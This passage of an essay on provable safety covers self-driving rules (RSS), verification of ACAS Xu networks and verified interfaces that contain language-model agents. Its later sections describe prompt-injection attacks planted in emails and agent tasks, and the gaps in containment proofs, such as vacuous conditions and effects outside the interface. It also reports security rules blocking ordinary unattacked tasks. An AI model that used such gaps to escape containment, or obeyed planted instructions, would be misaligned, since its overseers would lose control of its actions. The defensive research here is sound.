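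The saving depends on c, which nobody can measure without data on joint failures. Showing directly that these failures are rare enough would take the billion hours that the method is supposed to save. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small because the sensors fail in different ways. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. In fog, a camera tends to miss things, while lidar tends to report things that aren't there. This argument is plausible for familiar problems, but the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also came from separate developers and still failed together on the difficult cases. An object that none of the developers had thought of might confuse all three systems.

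### Is provably safe driving feasible?

In 2024 David Manheim used RSS to answer critics who thought that proofs could achieve little in the physical world. He proposed building a guarantee in layers. Engineers would start with an operating system core proved free of common software faults. They would add sensors with known failure rates, as they already do for other safety equipment. A small program, proved correct, would then block any output of the learned driver that violates RSS. Together, the layers would limit the probability that the car causes a crash, even though the driver is a black box. Manheim did not claim that this would solve AI safety in general.

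The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A careful driver slows down when unsure what lies ahead, so a perception system has to estimate its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for conditions like those in the training data, but not for new ones. To detect something new, a system must represent it differently from everything familiar, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. Predicting what others on the road will do is subject to the same problem, since the car may meet toddlers, kangaroos or people riding a device that came on the market last month.

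Manheim agreed with the general statement but denied that it affected the narrower aim of not causing accidents. Dietterich has the better argument here, because under RSS a car that fails to recognise a person and hits them has caused the crash. The narrower aim therefore also depends on recognising new things. Manheim's plan covers this with a failure rate for the sensors, but that rate comes from tests and holds only while road conditions resemble those in the tests.

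Another commenter objected to Manheim's original statement that cars following RSS would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. They pointed out that the road might be icier than the car had estimated, or the car might misread its layout. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and listed exceptions, including lightning and pedestrians who jump out. He also adopted Dietterich's suggested phrase, provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved only if the assumptions hold. Dietterich would measure progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions.

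One commenter also questioned whether a formula can define the cause of a crash. If a car skids on ice, the fault might lie with the car, the weather or the city that failed to salt the road. RSS gives a clear answer for the movements it describes, but courts will have to decide other cases.

Manheim's case still has some value, because a proof can rule out one kind of mistake, in which a car knows where everything is but still drives too close. Another reader asked whether rules strict enough to allow a proof would still let a car drive well, and the proof's practical value depends partly on the answer. Manheim thought such rules would, because the program mostly has to limit speed and check lane changes.

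### Trials on recorded traffic

Data from real motorways mostly support him. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared four sets of rules for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. From drone recordings of German motorways, they selected 99 severe cases in which one car cut in front of another. The human drivers had avoided a crash every time, so a good rule should too. The researchers also tested the rules on 243,897 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes where neither changed lane, so any braking would be unnecessary.

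| Rules | Crashes in 99 severe cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in UN Regulation 157 | 14 | 0 |
| "Competent and careful" driver in the same regulation | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

RSS braked needlessly in only 0.3% of the pairs, but when it did, it braked very hard, in one case cutting the car's speed by 25 m/s. The researchers' own Fuzzy Safety Model braked more often but gently, as people do. The models differ because RSS treats every situation as either safe or dangerous. Sudden hard braking can be dangerous if the driver behind doesn't expect it.

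In additional simulations, RSS caused crashes that would not have happened if the car had kept a steady speed. Another car was drifting slowly into the RSS car's lane. The RSS car was faster and would have passed before their paths met, but braking kept it in the way. These crashes do not contradict the theorem, because the drifting car broke the rules. RSS also failed in a few tests at very high speed, when the car in front braked much harder than the assumed 6 m/s².

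Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, examined 6,146 cases of one car following another on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe, but the researchers found it too conservative in normal traffic. They replaced the greatest possible acceleration during the response time with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small gap for stationary cars. In the example above, a car that was not accelerating could then follow at about 49 metres instead of 60, apart from the added gap. The change seems reasonable for a self-driving car, which can make sure that it does not speed up while it responds. With one of the two controllers they tested, the modified rules raised the average shortest time to collision in most near-crashes from 1.65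 to 4.08 seconds. (This is the time the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed.)

### From a formal model to a list of assumptions

Mobileye hoped that RSS would become a common standard. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety gains traction worldwide*, one of its executives chaired a project at IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, to adopt "a formal model" for the decisions of automated vehicles. The standard published in 2022, IEEE 2846, is narrower and lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model should take into account, such as how hard they might brake. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety notes that the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

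IEEE (2026) reports that a May 2026 amendment added more situations and types of road user. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye or Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017. The industry has therefore agreed on which assumptions developers need to state, but not on using RSS to apply them.

Regulators have also chosen other methods. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated driving on motorways, compares a car with simulated drivers. During work on an amendment, experts proposed both RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model, and Mattas and colleagues write that the latter, their own model, succeeded. Simulated drivers are also an imperfect benchmark. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) found that the regulation's two simulated drivers behaved rather differently from real drivers in 38 near-crashes.

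On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system does not pose an unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on this argument, safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. A manufacturer could include a proof about RSS in its safety case, but would still have to justify the proof's assumptions and the vehicle's perception system by other means.

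Researchers continue to use RSS. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls it widely adopted and uses a less cautious version of the RSS distances to generate difficult test situations. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that run some driving functions on remote computers. Mobileye still presents RSS as one of its core technologies. Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to carry passengers in its own driverless taxis in an American city in 2027.

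## Aircraft collision avoidance: proved networks in an unsafe loop

Engineers can also try to prove that a trained network behaves correctly without a guard. The best-known test of this approach used a research prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In 2017 a program proved 130 statements about the prototype's neural networks. Five years later, two researchers showed that the same networks could steer a drone into another aircraft.

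### From one large table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is part of a planned successor to TCAS, the warning system that all large airliners must carry. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes within range, ACAS Xu gives the drone one of five advisories. Four are turns, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second), to the left or right. The fifth is "clear of conflict", which means that the drone need not turn.

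The designers used an algorithm to compute the best advisory for a huge number of situations in advance, and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and there was concern that certified aircraft computers could not hold it (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how to address this by training neural networks to imitate the table. The networks need about a thousandth of the storage.

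Seven numbers describe a situation. Two of them select one of 45 networks: the previous advisory, which has 5 possible values, and the time until the aircraft reach the same height, which the designers reduced to 9 values. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

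A network also gives advice for situations that fall between the table's entries. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not show that a network never goes wrong between the tested points, so researchers tried to prove it.

At the time, the developers of ACAS Xu were concentrating on the table, and the networks were only a possible replacement for it. Findings about the networks, good or bad, therefore do not show how a certified ACAS Xu would behave.

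### Proving a property by splitting it into cases

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. It works like a switch, which is on when the sum is positive and off otherwise. A tiny network with two such units, A and B, shows how a proof works:

y = A − B, where A = max(0, x), B = max(0, x − 1), and x lies between 0 and 2

The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. A lies between 0 and 2, and B between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, but they include the case where A is 0 and B is 1, which cannot happen because both depend on the same x. If the specification is y ≤ 1, the bounds are too loose to show whether it holds.

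Splitting the problem at x = 1, where B switches on, gives an exact answer:

- If x is between 0 and 1, B is 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y always lies between 0 and 1, which proves the specification. Within each case, the network is a linear formula, and fast methods exist for those. But three hundred switches can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method always solves it quickly.

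### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Katz and colleagues built a solver called Reluplex that needs to examine only a small fraction of these combinations. It searches for an input that violates the property, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities.

Reluplex treats the number entering a switch and the number leaving it as separate unknowns, which may temporarily break the switch's rule. It repeatedly repairs numbers that are outside their limits, then pairs that break the rule. It splits the search into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same switch five times.

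The solver also tightens the limits as it goes. Suppose it is looking for an input to the tiny network that makes y at least 1.5. B is never negative, so A must be at least 1.5, and so must x. Then x − 1 is at least 0.5, so both switches are on and y is 1, which contradicts the assumption. This rules out a violation without any splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the switches was often enough to settle all the others. The solver can also trace a contradiction to the split that caused it and abandon all later splits at once.

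On eight simple test questions, with a limit of four hours each, none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then tried ten more realistic properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 |
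| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the network orders a turn | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: the network orders a turn | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
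| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The researchers later judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it.

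Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 combinations of property and network in the competition's ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. These included the five on which Reluplex had run out of time.

### Collisions that the proofs did not cover

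Every property in the table concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories, because each turn changes the next second's inputs. Property 3, for example, covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the network's advisory, though correct, comes too late to help.

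Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that following the advisories prevents collisions, and suggested this as a topic for later work. Bak and Tran (2022) took it up in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the closed loop, in which the networks steer the aircraft and the aircraft's movement determines the networks' next inputs. Their assumptions favoured the system:

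- The intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors make no errors.

They counted it as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and checked for this once a second. The analysis worked backwards:

1. Round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the networks. The networks then have finitely many possible inputs, and a program can simply run them on each one.
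2. Start with every possible near-collision and calculate where the aircraft could have been a second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no states are left, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, the rounded system is unsafe.
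5. Replay any unsafe path with the original networks, without rounding.

Over the full range of speeds the networks were meant to handle, this usually found a near-collision in the original system within a minute. In one case, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder was catching up from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back. The loop had no shield that could have blocked the turn.

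A third near-collision points to a likely design fault. A few seconds before it, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. The rounded system has no near-collisions if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, whose inputs are not rounded. They found a near-collision in the original system too, with the drone flying at between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

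Engineers could fly the rounded version, which usually performs slightly worse. It would behave like a large table again, but fit into 3 megabytes. The method works for a network of any size or design because it doesn't depend on the network's internals, but it needs inputs few enough to list, such as five numbers rather than the many thousands in a photograph.

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for aircraft that stayed at the same height, and another 100 for aircraft whose heights were converging. Batches averaged 17 near-collisions at the same height and 0.07 with converging heights, so more than nine in ten of the converging batches would normally contain none. By the rule of three, a tester who saw a batch with no near-collisions could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 2 in a million. That would be true, since the rate was about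 1 in 21 million, but the tester would not have learned of the fault.

These rates do not predict accidents in real traffic, because the simulations drew every speed and direction equally often. Most of the simulated near-collisions involved a very slow drone and a very fast intruder. Designers usually judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions over many realistic encounters, and the prototype might do well by that measure. But a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few. A better specification might accept encounters that no advisory could resolve but forbid the system from turning a safe encounter into a collision. The tail chase shows that the prototype would fail that specification too.

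Verifiers can check a loop directly if the network under test includes the machine's movement. Ladner and colleagues describe 12 problems of this kind, for simulated machines with two to six state variables. In each, the verifier must determine whether a controller keeps the machine inside a proposed safe set. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. Another set of problems concerns the stability of a flying drone, whose movement is represented by a trained network. Those proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the network matches the drone's actual movement.

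### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. The result of a long sum can thus depend on the order of the additions, which differs between programs and chips.

Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. A verifier had proved for certain images that no change to the pixels within a set limit would alter the classification. Jia and Rinard dimmed such an image until the proof barely held, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the result, and then added tiny random changes. They tried this on 32 images per classifier,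 with five ways of running each classifier. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the classifier got wrong even though it was within the proved limit.

An ordinary image would rarely lie so close to the edge, so this matters mainly when an adversary chooses the inputs. Jia and Rinard also considered an adversary who supplies the network. They designed a network that a second verifier, CROWN, wrongly certified, and found inputs that violated the certified property in all five ways of running the network. A buyer who relied on such a verifier would still have to trust the seller, even though proofs are supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

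The experiments did not involve ACAS Xu, but Reluplex has the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They checked regularly that the errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. A verifier can instead allow for the largest possible rounding error, but its proof then applies only to particular ways of running the network. Designers can also restrict a network to numbers coarse enough that rounding errors cannot affect the result.

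### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The annual competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can do. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it had 13 programs and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It calculates bounds as linear formulas in the inputs, which loses less information than the simple ranges in the example above, and splits cases where the bounds are still too loose. Its results for some of the networks were:

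| Network | Parameters | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The 2022 VGG16 problems concern only whether small changes to particular photographs alter the result, and some change a single pixel. When the inputs hardly vary, most switches cannot change their setting, so there are few cases to examine. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger ranges of inputs.

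The verifiers have to be trusted too, and eight of the 13 gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had created it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. ACT proved all 200 transformer problems, but a faulty verifier could also have got a perfect score, because the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed these problems, had removed most cases with known violations. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The competition does not yet require verifiers to supply proof certificates, but its organisers want to do so in the long term.

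Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries a similar analysis on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. In one setting, the method certified 40% of the predictions. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, because tests with a factor of 1.5 found false certificates. Tests with the higher factor found none, but this does not prove that there are none. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 and more than two million times as many as the competition's transformers.

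Useful properties of language are hard to state, even for small networks. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise medical questions, or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can handle them safely. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It did for 418 boxes and did not for 662. A proof for one of the 418 does not cover a new wording that falls outside the box, and it assumes that the language model has placed the sentence correctly.

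## Language-model agents behind a verified interface

No verifier can yet prove useful properties of a large language model's own network. Engineers can instead restrict what the model can write or what the surrounding software does in response.

### Masking the next word

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Grammar-constrained output adds a small program that assigns zero probability to every token that would break a given grammar and rescales the other probabilities.

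Suppose an assistant may write only payment requests, which consist of the word "pay", a name from a list and a whole number of pounds from 1 to 500. After "pay", the program masks everything except the listed names. After "50", it allows only another zero or the end of the request. It must also mask any token after which no valid request can be completed, just as a shield excludes states from which no action is safe. Every finished request then has the right form, however badly the model was trained.

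The guarantee covers only the form of the output. "Pay plumber 450" fits the grammar even if the money is owed to the electrician. A grammar can also make answers worse. Suppose it allows only "yes" or "no" when the model is asked whether a bill has been paid, and the model gives "unclear" a probability of 90%, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. Masking removes "unclear" and rescales the others to 60% and 40%, so the reader gets a definite answer to which the model had given a low probability. Adding "unclear" to the grammar would solve this case, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it.

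A system called Agent-C uses a stricter kind of mask, which blocks tokens that would lead to a forbidden sequence of actions, such as opening a customer's records before checking who is asking. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues' survey of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), reports that Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task-completion score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the mask steered it to a permitted alternative instead of stopping it. However, the trials covered only retail and airline tasks, and the survey gives the evidence for perfect compliance its lowest rating.

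### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

An agent is a language model that can use tools. Ordinary software, called an agentic framework, reads the model's output and carries out the action it describes, such as opening a file. In *Containment Verification* (2026), Moon and Varshney prove that such a framework obeys a policy, without assuming anything about the model.

The framework accepts only typed actions, each of which is one of a fixed set of kinds and has details in a fixed form. The proof represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any such action at any time. It therefore covers every possible model, just as the water heater's guard worked with any controller.

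The proof uses two descriptions of the framework: a short one of how it should respond to each action, and a detailed one of how it works. Moon and Varshney's theorem has three conditions:

1. In the short description, every effect complies with the policy, whatever actions arrive and in whatever order.
2. The two descriptions start in matching states, and the short one can match every step of the detailed one with a step for the same action.
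3. Whenever a step in the short description complies, the matching step in the detailed one also complies.

If these conditions hold, every effect in the detailed description complies with the policy. The argument goes one step at a time, as it did for the water heater. The starting states match, so the first steps match and lead to matching states, and so on for as long as the agent runs. A refused action counts as a step with no effect.

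The theorem applies to a real agent only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. A fault in the operating system could break it, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can access on its computer. The trusted base also includes the policy, the definition of "matching", the verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into typed actions. It does not include the model, its training or its instructions.

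Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, through an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its compiler produced the Python program that runs. When they sent this program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted effects.

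A pipeline that used two Claude models produced the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran it four times, on one agent that reads files and another that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

In some runs but not others, the model that wrote the safety conditions had no access to the framework's code, so that it would not simply describe what the code already did. For the document agent, the prepared template had no suitable place to record one kind of effect. The model with access to the code left the nearest field blank, so the safety condition required every entry in an empty list to comply, which is true of any program. The condition passed three automatic quality checks and Dafny proved it, so a valid proof can leave an effect unmonitored. Moon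 and Varshney propose also checking that such a list can have entries.

A narrower interface allows a stronger guarantee. If one of the actions is "run any command", the policy can restrict little of what that command does. Truthfulness and manipulation are also outside the method's scope, because they depend on what a text means to its reader. The four runs tested the proofs and did not measure how well an agent works behind the interface.

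### A limit on payments

Payments suit this method because the rule concerns names and amounts. Suppose an agent may pay only listed payees, at most £500 at a time and £1,000 a day. Let s be the total it has paid today. The framework carries out a request to pay x pounds to p only if p is on the list, x is more than 0 and at most 500, and s + x ≤ 1,000. It then adds x to s.

The total is £0 at the start of the day. A permitted payment leaves it at £1,000 or less, and a refused one leaves it unchanged. The daily loss therefore cannot exceed £1,000, whatever the model requests. One day might go as follows:

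| Request | Decision | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| £450 to the plumber, for a repair | Paid | £450 |
| £600 to the landlord, for rent | Refused, over £500 | £450 |
| £500 to the landlord, in part payment | Paid | £950 |
| £100 to the electrician, for a new socket | Refused, would exceed £1,000 | £950 |
| £50 to the plumber, for a bill that came from the electrician | Paid | £1,000 |

The last payment is a mistake, but it satisfies the rule because the plumber is on the list. The rule also blocked payment of two genuine bills. The owner can raise the limits so that fewer bills are delayed, but this permits larger losses. Even a limit of £1,000 a day allows a loss of £30,000 in a 30-day month if nobody checks the account.

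The proof also assumes that s is correct. The bank's fees must count towards it, the agent must have no other way to pay, and only the owner may change the list. The framework must also record each payment before it checks the next request. If s were £600 and the framework checked two requests for £400 at once, each would appear to fit, but together they would bring the total to £1,400. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out such simultaneous events.

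A stricter rule could require each payment to match the payee and amount on an approved invoice. This would stop the £50 mistake, provided whoever approved the invoice read it correctly. If a language model approves the invoices, the trusted base again includes a black box.

### Requests that carry their own proofs

For some goals, nobody can write down in advance which actions are safe. For example, describing a crash is much easier than listing every situation in which accelerating might lead to one. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) therefore have the agent prove that each action it requests is safe. The agent has to show only that the requested action is permitted, whereas a shield computes the whole set of permitted actions. The idea extends proof-carrying code, on which Tegmark and Omohundro also built their proposal.

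The owner, or two parties who do business with each other, write a contract whose clauses must hold at every moment. A program called the Airlock controls all the agent's tools. For each request, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof it receives and uses the tool only if the proof is correct. The proof must cover every situation that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see. In each one, two things must hold:

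- The model of the tool covers the request.
- Every state that the model allows while the tool is working satisfies the clauses.

If the model were not required to cover the request, a request it did not describe would pass, because no modelled outcome would break a clause. The same kind of vacuous truth passed in the PocketFlow experiment.

The world may change while a proof is being written. The Airlock therefore takes regular readings and runs its own control routine, which can, for example, end the contract before a deadline passes. Each request specifies the reading it is based on and how many rounds of this routine may run before the tool is used. The proof must hold for every state that could arise within those rounds, and the Airlock rejects a request that comes too late.

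Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to one consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The hotel is then rated 5, and a second request returns the same rating, so the agent books another hotel rated 8. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that it has booked every night and that the consulate has granted the visa.

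Their main theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. It needs four assumptions:

1. The proof checker never accepts a false proof.
2. The models of the tools include everything that can happen while the tools are working.
3. The control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses, and keeps it in such states.
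4. The Airlock runs as described.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent, but they can be hard to establish, particularly the one about the tools, because hotels cancel bookings and prices change. The proof checker is part of Lean, which has had faults, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest also using independent checkers. The hotel rating comes from a language model that both parties agreed to accept as the judge, so the contract guarantees a recorded rating of 7 but not a pleasant hotel.

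Such proofs would add little for the payment limit, since a program can check directly whether 950 + 50 is at most 1,000. They are more useful for rules that no program can decide quickly, but then the agent has to find the proof. Lean can prove routine arithmetic automatically, and the agent can pass harder cases to an AI system that specialises in proofs. If neither finds a proof, the action has to wait even if it is safe, and the undecidability theorems lead us to expect such cases.

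### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

An assistant that reads email may come across text written to manipulate it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents such text from adding steps to the assistant's plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work:

- A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. It never sees the emails or documents.
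- A reading model extracts information from them, such as a client's address, but cannot use any tools.
- An interpreter runs the program. It labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against the security rules before it uses a tool.

A misleading email can still cause the reading model to extract the wrong address, but the labels let a rule forbid sending money to an address that came from an email.

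CaMeL's protection comes from this design, and nobody has formally verified the software. Nikolaou and colleagues add a partial check called CaMeLoT, which translates the planning model's program into a diagram of everything it might do and has a verifier examine every path before the agent takes its first step. It can therefore check rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so this was not a general comparison. CaMeLoT cannot replace CaMeL's checks, because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, become known only while the plan is running.

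They also gave both systems 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks without any attack, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed with either system | 42 |
| Completed with CaMeL only | 7 |
| Completed with CaMeLoT only | 9 |
| Blocked by both | 17 |
| Allowed by both, but the plan did not do what the user wanted | 22 |

CaMeL therefore completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The security rules led both systems to block 17 tasks even though there was no attack to stop. A better planning model would probably reduce the 22 failures. The researchers did not run the tasks without protection, so the table does not show how many tasks CaMeL itself prevented from being completed.

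In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. The researchers set no security rules, so the drop comes only from separating the planner from the data. Because the planner cannot see the data, it needs a description of the data's format in advance, and the researchers had to describe the output of every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

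CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended it to groups of agents, which lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. On a different set of tasks, they planted hostile instructions in 949 cases for each model. Without protection, the agents carried out 12.9% of these instructions on average. The share fell to 0.2% with CaMeL and to zero with the extended version.

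GPT-5.5 carried out none of the planted instructions even without protection, so in this test CaMeL made it less useful and gave it no measurable benefit. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have had some success against every leading model tested. The argument for accepting this loss of usefulness therefore depends on attacks that such a test does not include.

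### Translating wishes into rules

All these systems enforce rules that somebody has to write in a formal language. Owners who cannot write them may ask a language model to translate, and Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the main bottleneck. Their evidence comes mostly from a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote 96.1% of its translations in valid PDDL, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%.

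Masking could make every translation well-formed, but it would do little to correct their meaning. Only 3.9% of GPT-4o's translations were malformed, so even if masking turned all of these into correct ones, just 28.7% of its translations would be correct.

A wrong translation is dangerous because every later step can still work correctly. Suppose the owner says "no more than £1,000 a day", and the model writes x ≤ 1,000 for each payment instead of s + x ≤ 1,000 for the day's total. The formula is valid and the framework always enforces it, but the agent can spend any amount in a day by splitting it into payments of £1,000 or less.

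Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as very low, because they come from a single benchmark. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may translate much better. Some systems ask the user about ambiguous requests or split a long requirement into simpler parts, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. CaMeLoT has the language model choose from ten kinds of rule, such as "A must happen before B", and fill in the names of the tools. An ordinary program then rejects unknown tools and writes the formula. This rules out malformed formulas, but the model can still choose the wrong rule.

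### Blocking unsafe steps and finishing the task

A system that blocks unsafe steps may still fail to complete tasks safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models acting as customer service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In one version, the same model also checked each proposed action against the company's rules and could send it back for revision. A task counted as safe only if the agent never broke a rule.

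| Model and company | Completed without checks (safely) | Completed with checks (safely) | Tokens used with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 23.3% (0.0%) | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) | 2.6 times as many |
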